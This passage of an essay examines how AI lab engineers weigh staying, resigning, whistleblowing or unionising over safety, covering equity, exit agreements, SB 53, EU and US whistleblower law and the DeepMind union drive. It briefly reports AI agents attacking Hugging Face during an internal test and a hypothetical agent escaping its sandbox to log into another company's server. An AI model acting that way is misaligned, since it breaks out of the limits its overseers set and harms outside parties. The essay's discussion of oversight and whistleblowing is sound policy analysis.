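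thezvi replies that anyone who helps to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. He also thinks that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon's resignation is the best evidence for him, and the resignations of Sharma and Leike are much weaker.

The argument for staying depends on what the engineer does. O'Callahan was making AI faster, so when he left, the work he feared had one fewer engineer, at least until Google replaced him. If Ruth leaves, her lab loses somebody who looks for reasons to delay a release, and her replacement may not look as hard. Alexander's objection is therefore much stronger for safety researchers than for people who design chips.

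Even a modest difference in departure rates would change a workforce quickly. A hypothetical lab has 1,000 engineers, 300 of whom are seriously worried. Each year, 20% of the worried engineers and 10% of the others leave, and 15% of their replacements are worried. After three years, about 200 worried engineers remain. The lab hasn't dismissed anyone, but its managers now hear a third fewer objections, and its engineers will appear to have become more relaxed in the next staff survey.

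Staying has drawbacks too. An employer can point to its worried employees as proof that it is careful. Korbak's remark about being allowed to criticise OpenAI was good publicity for the company. After OpenAI dismissed him, it defended the decision in a statement that also praised the three for their willingness to speak up. Someone who stays to build influence may also keep saving it for a more important dispute and never use it.

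*Safety researchers should take a public stance (2025)* argues that people who joined a lab to make AI safer, but would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race, should say so publicly. A lab would then find it harder to use them as reassurance about safety. Balesni came close to this when he published his estimate of the chance of extinction. He lost his job within months, though OpenAI says this was for other reasons.

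Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wants staff to object loudly inside their companies and sometimes to quit and speak out. He thinks such pressure has achieved a lot for the modest effort involved, partly because many people at the labs want to do the right thing and partly because companies fear losing staff and potential recruits who come to see them as villains. Employees can also object to a dangerous decision the same day, while governments may react too slowly.

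His main example is a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The draft would have overridden much of the states' AI legislation. It would also have let the federal government stop a dangerous training run only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one particular court that the risk was imminent, and the order would have lapsed after 45 days. After heavy criticism online, Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company promised to rewrite the part about the states. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to keep up the pressure. But he also complained that the company's secrecy had made it very hard for insiders to object, and staff who stay in order to influence the company can't influence a plan they don't know about.

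Engineers who resign and engineers who stay can also depend on each other. METR's report shocked Coxon into leaving, and METR could write it partly because Korbak had stayed at OpenAI, where he helped the investigators and argued for giving them more access. If every worried engineer had left OpenAI with Leike in 2024, the company might still have let METR in, but the investigators would have had fewer allies there. Without Coxon, far fewer people would have heard about METR's findings.

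Engineers who stay are in a stronger position if their managers believe they might leave. Ruth could decide before the next release which test results would make her resign, and tell a few colleagues so that she can't quietly change those criteria later. Her lab could probably manage without her, but it would find the threat much harder to ignore if ten colleagues had made the same decision. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander's follow-up to the dispute, reports that people who plan to stay at the labs are increasingly interested in organising.

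## How do pay, contracts and law affect who speaks?

An engineer deciding whether to stay, leave or speak out has to work out what she could lose by each choice. At an AI lab, much of that is equity. Contracts can increase the potential loss, and whistleblower laws protect her from only some of it.

### What an engineer loses by leaving

Technology companies usually give new engineers shares, or rights to shares, that vest over four years. Traditionally, nothing vests until the first anniversary (the "cliff"). A quarter vests then, and the rest vests in monthly or quarterly instalments. In December 2025 OpenAI reportedly abolished the cliff for new staff, so a recruit alarmed by what she sees in her first few months there now loses less by leaving.

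Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth joined her lab two years ago with a grant of 40,000 shares, then worth $2 million at $50 each. The price has risen to $150. Half of the grant has vested, so she owns shares worth $3 million, and another $3 million will vest if she stays two more years. If she resigns over the release, she forfeits the unvested $3 million.

A rival lab might offer her a new four-year grant of $2 million. Only half of that would vest in the next two years, so at today's prices she would still be $2 million worse off than if she had stayed, even if her salary did not fall. An engineer therefore loses the most by leaving a lab whose value has risen quickly, because a new employer will grant shares at today's price.

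If Ruth leaves the lab, she loses her unvested shares regardless of why she leaves or what she says afterwards. Vesting discourages her from complaining while she works there, because the lab can dismiss her at will and she would then lose those shares. Once she has left, she loses no more equity by criticising the lab, unless it can also withhold vested shares from its critics.

| What Ruth does | Loss if her vested shares are safe | Loss if the lab can withhold them from critics |
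|---|---|---|
| Stays and keeps her job | $0 | $0 |
| Leaves quietly | $3 million | $3 million |
| Leaves and criticises the lab | $3 million | $6 million |

Even vested shares may be hard to sell. A private company's shares have no open market, and employees can generally sell only when the company arranges a sale to investors. In October 2025 OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way, but only people who had held theirs for at least two years could take part. A company that decides who may sell keeps leverage over former employees for years. Stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, can make leaving even harder. Many companies give departing employees about 90 days to use their vested options, and those who can't afford the price and the tax lose them.

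A public offering eventually frees employees from depending on these company-run sales, but it can make them more cautious until then. Insiders usually have to wait about six months after a company lists before they can sell, so an engineer who expects a listing next year has good reason to avoid a scandal this year. After she has sold, having a few million dollars would make it much easier to resign on principle.

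### Do stock options keep employees quiet?

The best-known evidence comes from accounting fraud. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal studied American firms that had misreported their accounts. While misreporting, these firms granted ordinary employees more stock options than similar firms did, and more than they granted in other years. The misreporting firms that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

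Call and his colleagues concluded that managers used stock options to discourage whistleblowing, and that it worked. Employees whose options would become worthless if the fraud came out have a reason to say nothing. But firms did not grant the options at random. A firm with inflated profits may grant more of them because it is hiring and its share price is rising, and those same conditions may keep its staff contented and less inclined to report fraud.

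AI labs grant equity mainly to compete for scarce researchers, and the study gives no evidence that they do so to hide anything. But equity gives employees an incentive to stay quiet whatever managers intend. That incentive may be stronger when the concern is safety rather than accounting fraud, because an employee who reports fraud can point to a crime.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing vested equity and being shut out of share sales. They faced the same choice as Ruth, the invented example in the last column of the table.

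Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned the month before, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he was risking at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo said it made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that he had signed and that contained similar terms. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not hold them to their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

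If Altman was right that OpenAI never carried out its threat, the fear of losing the money was enough to deter people from speaking. OpenAI backed down because of press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

In July 2024 whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said the company could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators. They also said OpenAI made staff waive their right to whistleblower compensation. The SEC can pay an informant 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in a large case, one of the few financial rewards that could compete with equity. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI denied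 ever trying to stop anyone from talking to regulators.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who complained about confidentiality agreements in June 2024 called their letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account. They asked the companies to adopt four principles:

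1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. It will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

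Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* welcomed the letter and saw it as a sign that staff were afraid to raise serious safety concerns. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, which also suggests that staff were afraid.

Platformer was less impressed, and asked in its headline what the whistleblowers weren't saying. This was a fair criticism, since the letter described no particular incident, but the signers were complaining about confidentiality agreements that made it hard to describe any. Platformer also thought the episode followed a pattern familiar from Meta and Google, in which a company funds an idealistic team and gradually loses interest, some of the team speak out, and the company dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everybody's responsibility.

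Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that the fourth principle would in effect let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, which could be dangerous. His objection is stronger than Platformer's. The signers had accepted that people should first use a proper anonymous channel if one existed, but an engineer would still have to decide for herself when that channel had failed.

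### What California's law covers

California's SB 53, which Gavin Newsom signed a year after he vetoed SB 1047, contains the first legal protection written for American AI engineers. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Any employee of an AI developer can report a breach of the law to a government agency or a suitable manager. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. A large lab that ignores its own framework therefore breaks the law, and an accountant there can report this as safely as a researcher can. But the lab writes the framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

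Under SB 53, only a "covered employee" has explicit protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. This means an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that it is uncertain whom this definition covers. A court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophes. An engineer who makes chatbots answer faster and happens to notice something alarming would probably not qualify.

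Contractors don't qualify either, unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees. LawAI considers this a serious omission because labs often use contractors for safety testing.

The danger also has to be catastrophic. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in the value of anyone's shares doesn't count. And the model has to do one of the following:

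- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

LawAI calls the threshold of 50 deaths unprecedented. New York protects people who warn of significant harm to even one person.

A covered employee can take such a warning to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. SB 53 does not explicitly protect someone who goes to a newspaper, however urgent the danger. Large labs must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send them monthly updates and inform the directors every quarter. LawAI warns that managers could often guess who had written a report, especially if only a few people were allowed to use the channel.

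If the lab punishes a covered employee, the law makes it easier for her to win in court. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Such a rule would matter in a dispute described by Sayidali and colleagues. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right, and her complaint would be hard to fit into SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

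California can fine a company at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation. That amount is trivial for a large lab, which might worry more about the damages and publicity from a lawsuit.

### What European law covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects far more people than SB 53 does. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, job applicants and people who have already left. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. SB 53 doesn't, though LawAI points out that couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

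Since 2 August 2026, the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her report is true and within the directive's scope. She can report a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely, or conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. She can report to her employer or directly to a public authority.

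Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), have written a guide to the EU's whistleblower directive. They explain that an engineer can also go public without losing protection if the authority she reported to fails to act in time, normally within three months, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. If her employer punishes her, it has to show that the punishment had nothing to do with her report. But national laws differ, and the European Commission has found weaknesses in several of them.

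The AI Act limits what an AI engineer can report. According to AGORA's copy, the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether an engineer could report a danger that comes only from a lab's internal use of a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so some of the most worrying events at AI labs could fall outside what the Act lets engineers report.

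The Commission runs an online tool for reports about AI companies. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the tool accepts reports of harmful practices that could affect health, safety or public trust, as well as breaches of the Act. An engineer could therefore report a danger that breaks no law and find out later that the directive didn't protect her. Protection from retaliation also requires an employment contract under EU law, as AIWI warns, and most engineers at the big American labs don't have one.

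### The American bill

No federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI engineers. Federal employees have long been able to report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but workers at private companies generally have to show that someone broke a particular type of rule. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend the broader standard to AI companies and include dangers to national security. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal so far.

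The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses agreed before a dispute to keep these cases out of court. Transformer reports that Meta used an arbitration clause to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting the critical book she had published about the company. On stage in London, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached Facebook.

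In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried a faster route in late September, asking the Senate to pass his original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. That bill was still pending on 5 November.

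Legal 500 says that the original bill would protect independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues present that protection as an improvement added by the defence amendment. Neither version would pay people for whistleblowing. An engineer could get compensation if her employer retaliated, but not if her shares lost value after her warning became public.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, a month before its exit agreements became public, and published its whistleblowing policy that October. It replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. Anthropic has also published a whistleblowing policy. AIWI said in January that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not.

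OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers a wider range of concerns than SB 53. Anyone who works for the company, including contractors, can raise a good-faith concern that its technology might harm customers, other people or society. The concern doesn't have to involve a broken law or a minimum number of people at risk. The policy forbids retaliation and says staff can contact an outside authority without telling OpenAI first.

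AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes Anthropic's reporting policy as covering breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on the safeguards that more capable models need. The reporting policy would apparently not cover an Anthropic engineer's concern that those rules are too weak.

Anthropic promised more than OpenAI about public criticism. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it would not use non-disparagement terms to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. A few months earlier, it had acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained such terms. OpenAI's policy protects reports to authorities, but outside the EU it contains no stated protection for people who go to the press. It lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and using unapproved communication channels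 as misconduct, which became important when the company dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

OpenAI also handles a safety concern differently from an allegation of misconduct. An investigator decides whether alleged misconduct broke a rule. The compliance team reviews a safety concern by checking whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and it can refer the matter to senior leaders or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. If Ruth's research lead had the authority to approve the release and had read her test results, the compliance team could conclude that the process had worked.

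AIWI found that the new policy at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. But AIWI also found that the policy included no way to appeal and gave at-will staff no assurance that they could enforce its promise against retaliation where the law doesn't already forbid retaliation.

AIWI advises engineers to see an independent lawyer before using an internal channel for anything serious. It cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most people complain to their employer first, so most retaliation would follow internal complaints even if outside reports were just as risky.

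### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose that Ruth's lab could legally release the model that gave her break-in instructions, and that she wants to warn a government.

| Rule | Would it protect Ruth? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, reporting a danger | Probably not | A person would carry out the attack with the model's help |
| SB 53, reporting a breach | Only if the lab's framework rules out such a release | Otherwise she has no breach to report |
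| EU directive | Possibly, with an EU contract | She would need reasonable grounds to think the release breached the AI Act or defeated its purpose |
| Federal bill, if enacted | Probably | A substantial and specific danger would be enough |
| A company policy like OpenAI's | On paper | She may be unable to enforce it |

Ruth is very likely a covered employee under SB 53 because she tests models for dangerous behaviour. But the law includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. LawAI points out that an attack directed by a person would not count, however large it was, so Ruth's warning would fail this test even if she expected $10 billion of damage.

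Her other discovery, that an agent could escape its sandbox and log in to another company's server, fits the definition much better. But she would still need reasonable cause to believe that more than 50 people or $1 billion of property were at risk, and a stolen exam password doesn't suggest a risk that large. Before July 2026, an OpenAI engineer who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face would have had the same difficulty. Sayidali and colleagues use that example to argue for the federal bill.

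If Ruth were a contractor in California, SB 53 wouldn't protect her in either case. If she complained together with colleagues, labour law's protection for concerted activity might help, whether or not SB 53 applied.

SB 53 could save Ruth's job without giving anyone the authority to delay the release, so even a protected warning may achieve little. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives the companies' own incident reports, has no clear power to make a lab change its behaviour.

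### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to resist a general right to disclose. A lab may spend billions of dollars on training methods that a competitor could copy from a few pages of notes. Courts protect a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that let staff publish what they liked could lose its legal protection as well as its lead over competitors. An engineer may also misjudge a danger because she doesn't know about safeguards elsewhere in the company, and she can't take a disclosure back. Some warnings are themselves dangerous to publish, as a full account of Ruth's 6 failed trials would be, because it would contain instructions for a break-in.

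These are mostly arguments against publication, and they are much weaker against a confidential report to a regulator. Under SB 53 the public can't obtain employees' reports through a records request, and the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report on. Koivula and Koch say that in the EU a whistleblower can reveal a trade secret only if doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. A 2016 American law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, also protects people who reveal secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law, so it too leaves out an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law.

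Engineers could get some help without revealing secrets. Through AIWI's Third Opinion service, an insider can anonymously ask independent experts whether her worry is reasonable before she discloses anything confidential. The service would suit a general question about sandboxes better than one about a lab's unpublished model design.

Companies have tried to keep more than trade secrets quiet. Koch told Transformer that when AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. A whistleblowing policy doesn't reveal how to train a model. Non-disparagement clauses, including the lifetime one that Sofia Liguori published, are also hard to justify as protection for secrets, because confidentiality agreements already forbid engineers to reveal them. Non-disparagement clauses stop engineers from criticising the company even when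 they use only public information.

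## Could AI engineers unionise for safety?

Ten engineers who threaten to resign together are acting somewhat like a union, but few people in computing belong to one. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures showing that 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations are unionised, compared with 10% in other work. Software engineers rarely join unions in Britain either, according to *顺应新劳工法 谷歌英国允许工会进入办公室招募会员*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that relays Bloomberg. About 12% of British private-sector workers are union members, down from nearly 22% thirty years ago.

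Programmers have generally been able to leave a bad employer without losing much, so they have had less need than airline pilots to stay and fight for better conditions. A pilot's pay and schedule depend on seniority, and one who moves to another airline usually starts again at the bottom. Most pilots at the big American airlines belong to unions. The usual explanation for why few programmers do is that technology companies pay well and give their staff shares, a practice Steinhorn traces to Hewlett-Packard in the late 1930s, but pilots are also well paid. AI engineers with millions of dollars in unvested shares would lose them by leaving, so their position is now more like the pilots'.

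Engineers have formed strong unions before. Thousands of Boeing's engineers and technicians struck for 40 days in 2000, mainly over pay and benefits.

### A union without bargaining rights

The Alphabet Workers Union started in January 2021 with just over 200 members at Google and its parent company. American unions normally gain the right to bargain by winning a vote among a defined group of staff. The Alphabet Workers Union let any employee or contractor join, asked members for 1% of their pay, and campaigned on whatever they cared about, but it did not try to win bargaining rights for Google's engineers through such a vote. It now represents more than 1,000 people, according to Mother Jones' *Google workers tell their employer not to punish schools that don't want* (2026). Even if all of them were direct employees, they would make up only about half a per cent of Alphabet's staff.

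The union's latest campaign concerns AI in schools. In November 2026 Google announced that schools that turned off its Gemini AI tools would lose access to its search engine the following year. Engadget's *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools* reported that more than 500 employees signed the union's petition against this. An engineer in Google's education department told Mother Jones that most staff had not known about the decision before the public did. Managers acknowledged the petition but did not respond to its demands. New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, which have three of the country's largest school districts, were considering other search engines, which Google will probably find harder to ignore than the petition.

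The union has done better for contractors. People who work on Google Help through the outsourcing company Accenture won the union's first contract in December 2024. According to NABET-CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces American labour law, later found that Google had acted illegally by refusing to join talks on a second contract. So the contractors have a bargaining right that Google's engineers lack, even though the engineers have much more individual power.

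### The vote at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's staff in London are trying to get full union recognition, which would require Google to bargain with a union that represents them. In spring 2026, 98% of those who voted supported asking Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, but only CWU members at DeepMind could vote. Fortune reported that employees in general had held no such vote, and Google said the same. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives the percentage but not the number of voters.

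If 200 members voted and 196 said yes, that would be 98% of the voters but only 16% of the roughly 1,200 people in the London office. Union members are also the most likely to want their employer to recognise the union.

Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* (2026) lists what the workers wanted:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military;
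- the return of Google's promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds.

A DeepMind developer told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that before workers sought union recognition, management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of names each, and the communications team had given "non-answers" to questions at staff meetings. Some employees were now considering "research strikes", in which they would stop improving products such as Gemini but carry on with other work.

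On 19 May Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that this opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can impose recognition on an employer. They reportedly applied in November.

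### From an application to a ballot

Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that the London staff would vote soon, though she gave no date. The organisers hoped that more than half of the office would take part. But an application to the Committee does not by itself guarantee a ballot. The Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) describes the first two of these stages:

1. The Committee decides whether to accept the application. Unions no longer have to show at this point that most staff would probably support them, according to Nwaneke (2026), in *Employment Rights Act 2025*.
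2. The unions and the employer try to agree on the bargaining unit, the group of staff whom the unions would represent. If they can't, the Committee chooses it.
3. If most people in the unit already belong to the union, the Committee can grant recognition without a ballot.
4. Otherwise the staff vote, and a simple majority of those voting is enough.

The last rule replaces one that required unions to win the votes of at least 40% of the whole unit as well as a majority of the voters. In a unit of 1,200, a union needed at least 480 votes in favour, even on a low turnout. Now, if 600 people vote, 301 are enough.

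Other applications for union recognition have varied in speed and outcome. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) on the news site Politico granted its journalists recognition without a ballot, less than six months after their union applied. The Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) on an Apple shop in Cambridge took more than a year and went against the union, the CWU.

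The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns an earlier application that could be confused with DeepMind's because it involves the same two unions and Google UK. It dates from November 2025, before the DeepMind vote, and probably came from a wider campaign at Google UK. The complaints in Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* are about layoffs, pay and disciplinary procedures, and do not mention the military.

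Organisers could also lose a ballot. Rockstar Games, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*, agreed to a vote of its British staff in November 2026, after four months of meetings with their union. The staff rejected recognition by 75.3% to 24.7% on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). The vote took place during the launch of the company's biggest game in years, which may have helped management, but the voters were skilled software workers with an active union.

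DeepMind's organisers may soon find it easier to reach colleagues who haven't joined. Since 30 October, British employers have had to let unions meet staff at work or contact them electronically. Google's agreement with a third union, Prospect, covers about 7,000 employees but not those at DeepMind. DeepMind is expected to make a separate arrangement, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*.

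### What British law would let the union bargain over

Google told AFP that it had declined to bargain collectively on "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that management now argues staff could not negotiate over which contracts or technologies they work on.

Google is largely right about what the law would force it to do. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to discuss more. The unions could therefore win a ballot and still have no right to negotiate over weapons or an ethics body. Google could agree to discuss both, but the staff would have to persuade it.

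Google's AI engineers in Britain could strike to put pressure on the company, but British law protects a strike only if it is over a trade dispute, meaning one mainly about matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or duties. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, added that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract clause excusing its members from such broadcasts.

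The DeepMind demand for a right to refuse work resembles Denning's clause, so it is probably the easiest of the four to defend as a reason to strike. A demand that Google give up a military customer would be much harder to defend. In a 1982 case, another senior judge, Lord Cross, warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by asking the employer to write the union's demand into employment contracts. A court might apply this reasoning to a refusal clause too, but the clause would at least change what staff had to do each day.

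### Concerted activity in the United States

American engineers have some legal protection even without a union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects concerted activity, which means action by two or more employees over working conditions. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled under the Act that a Baltimore employer couldn't fire seven non-union machinists for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop.

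An engineer who complains to her manager alone and only for herself is not engaged in concerted activity. If she complains with a colleague or speaks for a group, they may be, but only if the law counts them as employees and their complaint is about work.

The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people with real authority to hire, discipline or direct others. Ruth's research lead, who threatened to fire her, would almost certainly be one. Courts also exclude managers who make or carry out the employer's policy. In 1980 the Supreme Court classed Yeshiva University's professors as managers because they effectively decided what the university taught and whom it admitted. An AI lab could argue that a senior scientist who chooses which models to train, or a safety researcher who can veto a release, is a manager too. Having more say over a release may therefore weaken an engineer's legal protection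 when she argues about it.

The Act also excludes self-employed contractors. It does cover people employed by an agency to rate a model's answers, but its protections apply mainly against the agency.

Whether a safety demand counts as a demand about working conditions depends on whose safety is at stake. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the National Labor Relations Act did not protect nurses who had called a state hotline about dangerous heat in a New York nursing home, because they had made the call for the residents' sake. By the same reasoning, AI engineers would probably have no protection if they demanded a delay because the model could help somebody break into a stranger's network. They would have a much better case if they asked for two more testers because the release schedule made them work every weekend.

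### Scott Alexander's proposal

In November 2026 Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten for organising staff at AI companies. He doesn't expect them to seek official recognition. He thinks two employees who put up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough to start, and that people who find "union" too hostile could call it a research council.

His legal argument is that many safety issues are also workplace issues. He lists audits, the staffing of safety teams and protection for whistleblowers. He thinks the automation of AI research is the most natural example, because it would also take over researchers' jobs. That would give colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe a reason to join.

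Employees can still strike over demands that have nothing to do with work, and lose only their protection from dismissal. He argues that scarcity would protect them instead, because a company won't fire dozens of good researchers at once if each is worth tens of millions of dollars.

American labour law supports some of these claims better than others.

| Claim or proposal | How well the law supports it |
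|---|---|
| Two employees can organise without a formal union | Well, but a sign doesn't protect a demand unrelated to work |
| Safety staffing and protection for whistleblowers are workplace issues | Well, if they affect the employees' own workload or job security |
| Outside audits are a workplace issue | Doubtful, since audits mainly protect other people |
| Automation of research is a workplace issue | Fairly well; Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly over AI and won limits on its use |
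| A company can replace strikers and fire them afterwards | Not quite; it can replace them permanently, but strikers who lose their places this way generally have a right to return when suitable jobs open |
| Staff can jointly refuse to build a particular design | Poorly, because the law doesn't usually protect people who refuse some tasks and keep drawing pay for the rest |

The last row matters most for safety. Engineers who object to one release would want to refuse that work and carry on with everything else, including safety research. But the law would generally protect them only if they stopped all work, and did so over a working condition. An American version of DeepMind's research strike would have the same weakness.

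Even a clear victory at the National Labor Relations Board might mean little to a highly paid researcher who was fired. The Board can order the company to rehire her and pay her lost wages, but it subtracts what she earned elsewhere in the meantime and can't fine the company. By the time she won, the model she objected to would probably have been on sale for a year or more.

Alexander's most ambitious idea is an agreement between staff at competing labs. In his example, OpenAI tells its researchers to build a looped transformer, and Altman says that Anthropic will otherwise build one first. This type of model runs its calculations repeatedly through the same layers, so it may write down less of its reasoning. OpenAI's organisers ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If they would, neither company has to fear that the other will build it first.

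American competition law gives workers' groups more freedom than companies, but they can lose it by combining with employers. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against an electricians' union in New York that had worked with local manufacturers and contractors to shut competitors out of the market. If Altman and Amodei quietly encouraged the two groups, a court could treat the arrangement as a pact between the companies. Alexander accepts that his example may be borderline legal and that a recognised union would have broader exemptions. He thinks a court case would take too long to matter and that the publicity would be useful.

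He also suggests that staff who trust their employer should organise to give it more options. But the 1935 Act forbids a company to control or fund an organisation that negotiates with it over working conditions, so a research council might be illegal if OpenAI's executives supported it too generously.

Secrecy is a more immediate problem, because the OpenAI organisers would have to tell people at Anthropic what their company planned to build. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and labour law doesn't give staff a general right to share trade secrets with a competitor's employees. Staff at the two companies could avoid this by agreeing on a principle in advance, such as refusing any design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read, without saying whether either company was working on one.

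Alexander says that a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is already helping interested employees and exploring ways to organise. He vouches for its leaders but doesn't say how many members it has or whether it has made any demands. For employees who would rather leave or blow the whistle, he recommends Psst, a non-profit that gives technology workers legal advice.

### How much pressure could they apply?

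DeepMind's engineers are hard to replace. Steinhorn reports that the company worries about losing staff and hasn't had layoffs for years, and that recruits struggle to catch up because the technology changes fast. Sofia Liguori, who helped to organise the union before she resigned, told her that systems such as Gemini need constant maintenance, so the companies that make them can't withstand strikes.

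Her point applies best to the engineers who keep a chatbot running. If they stopped work, customers could notice within days. A strike by researchers would delay the next model, which customers don't have yet, so management could wait longer before giving in. The lab might also fall behind its competitors without the world becoming any safer, so Alexander wants staff at several labs to act together.

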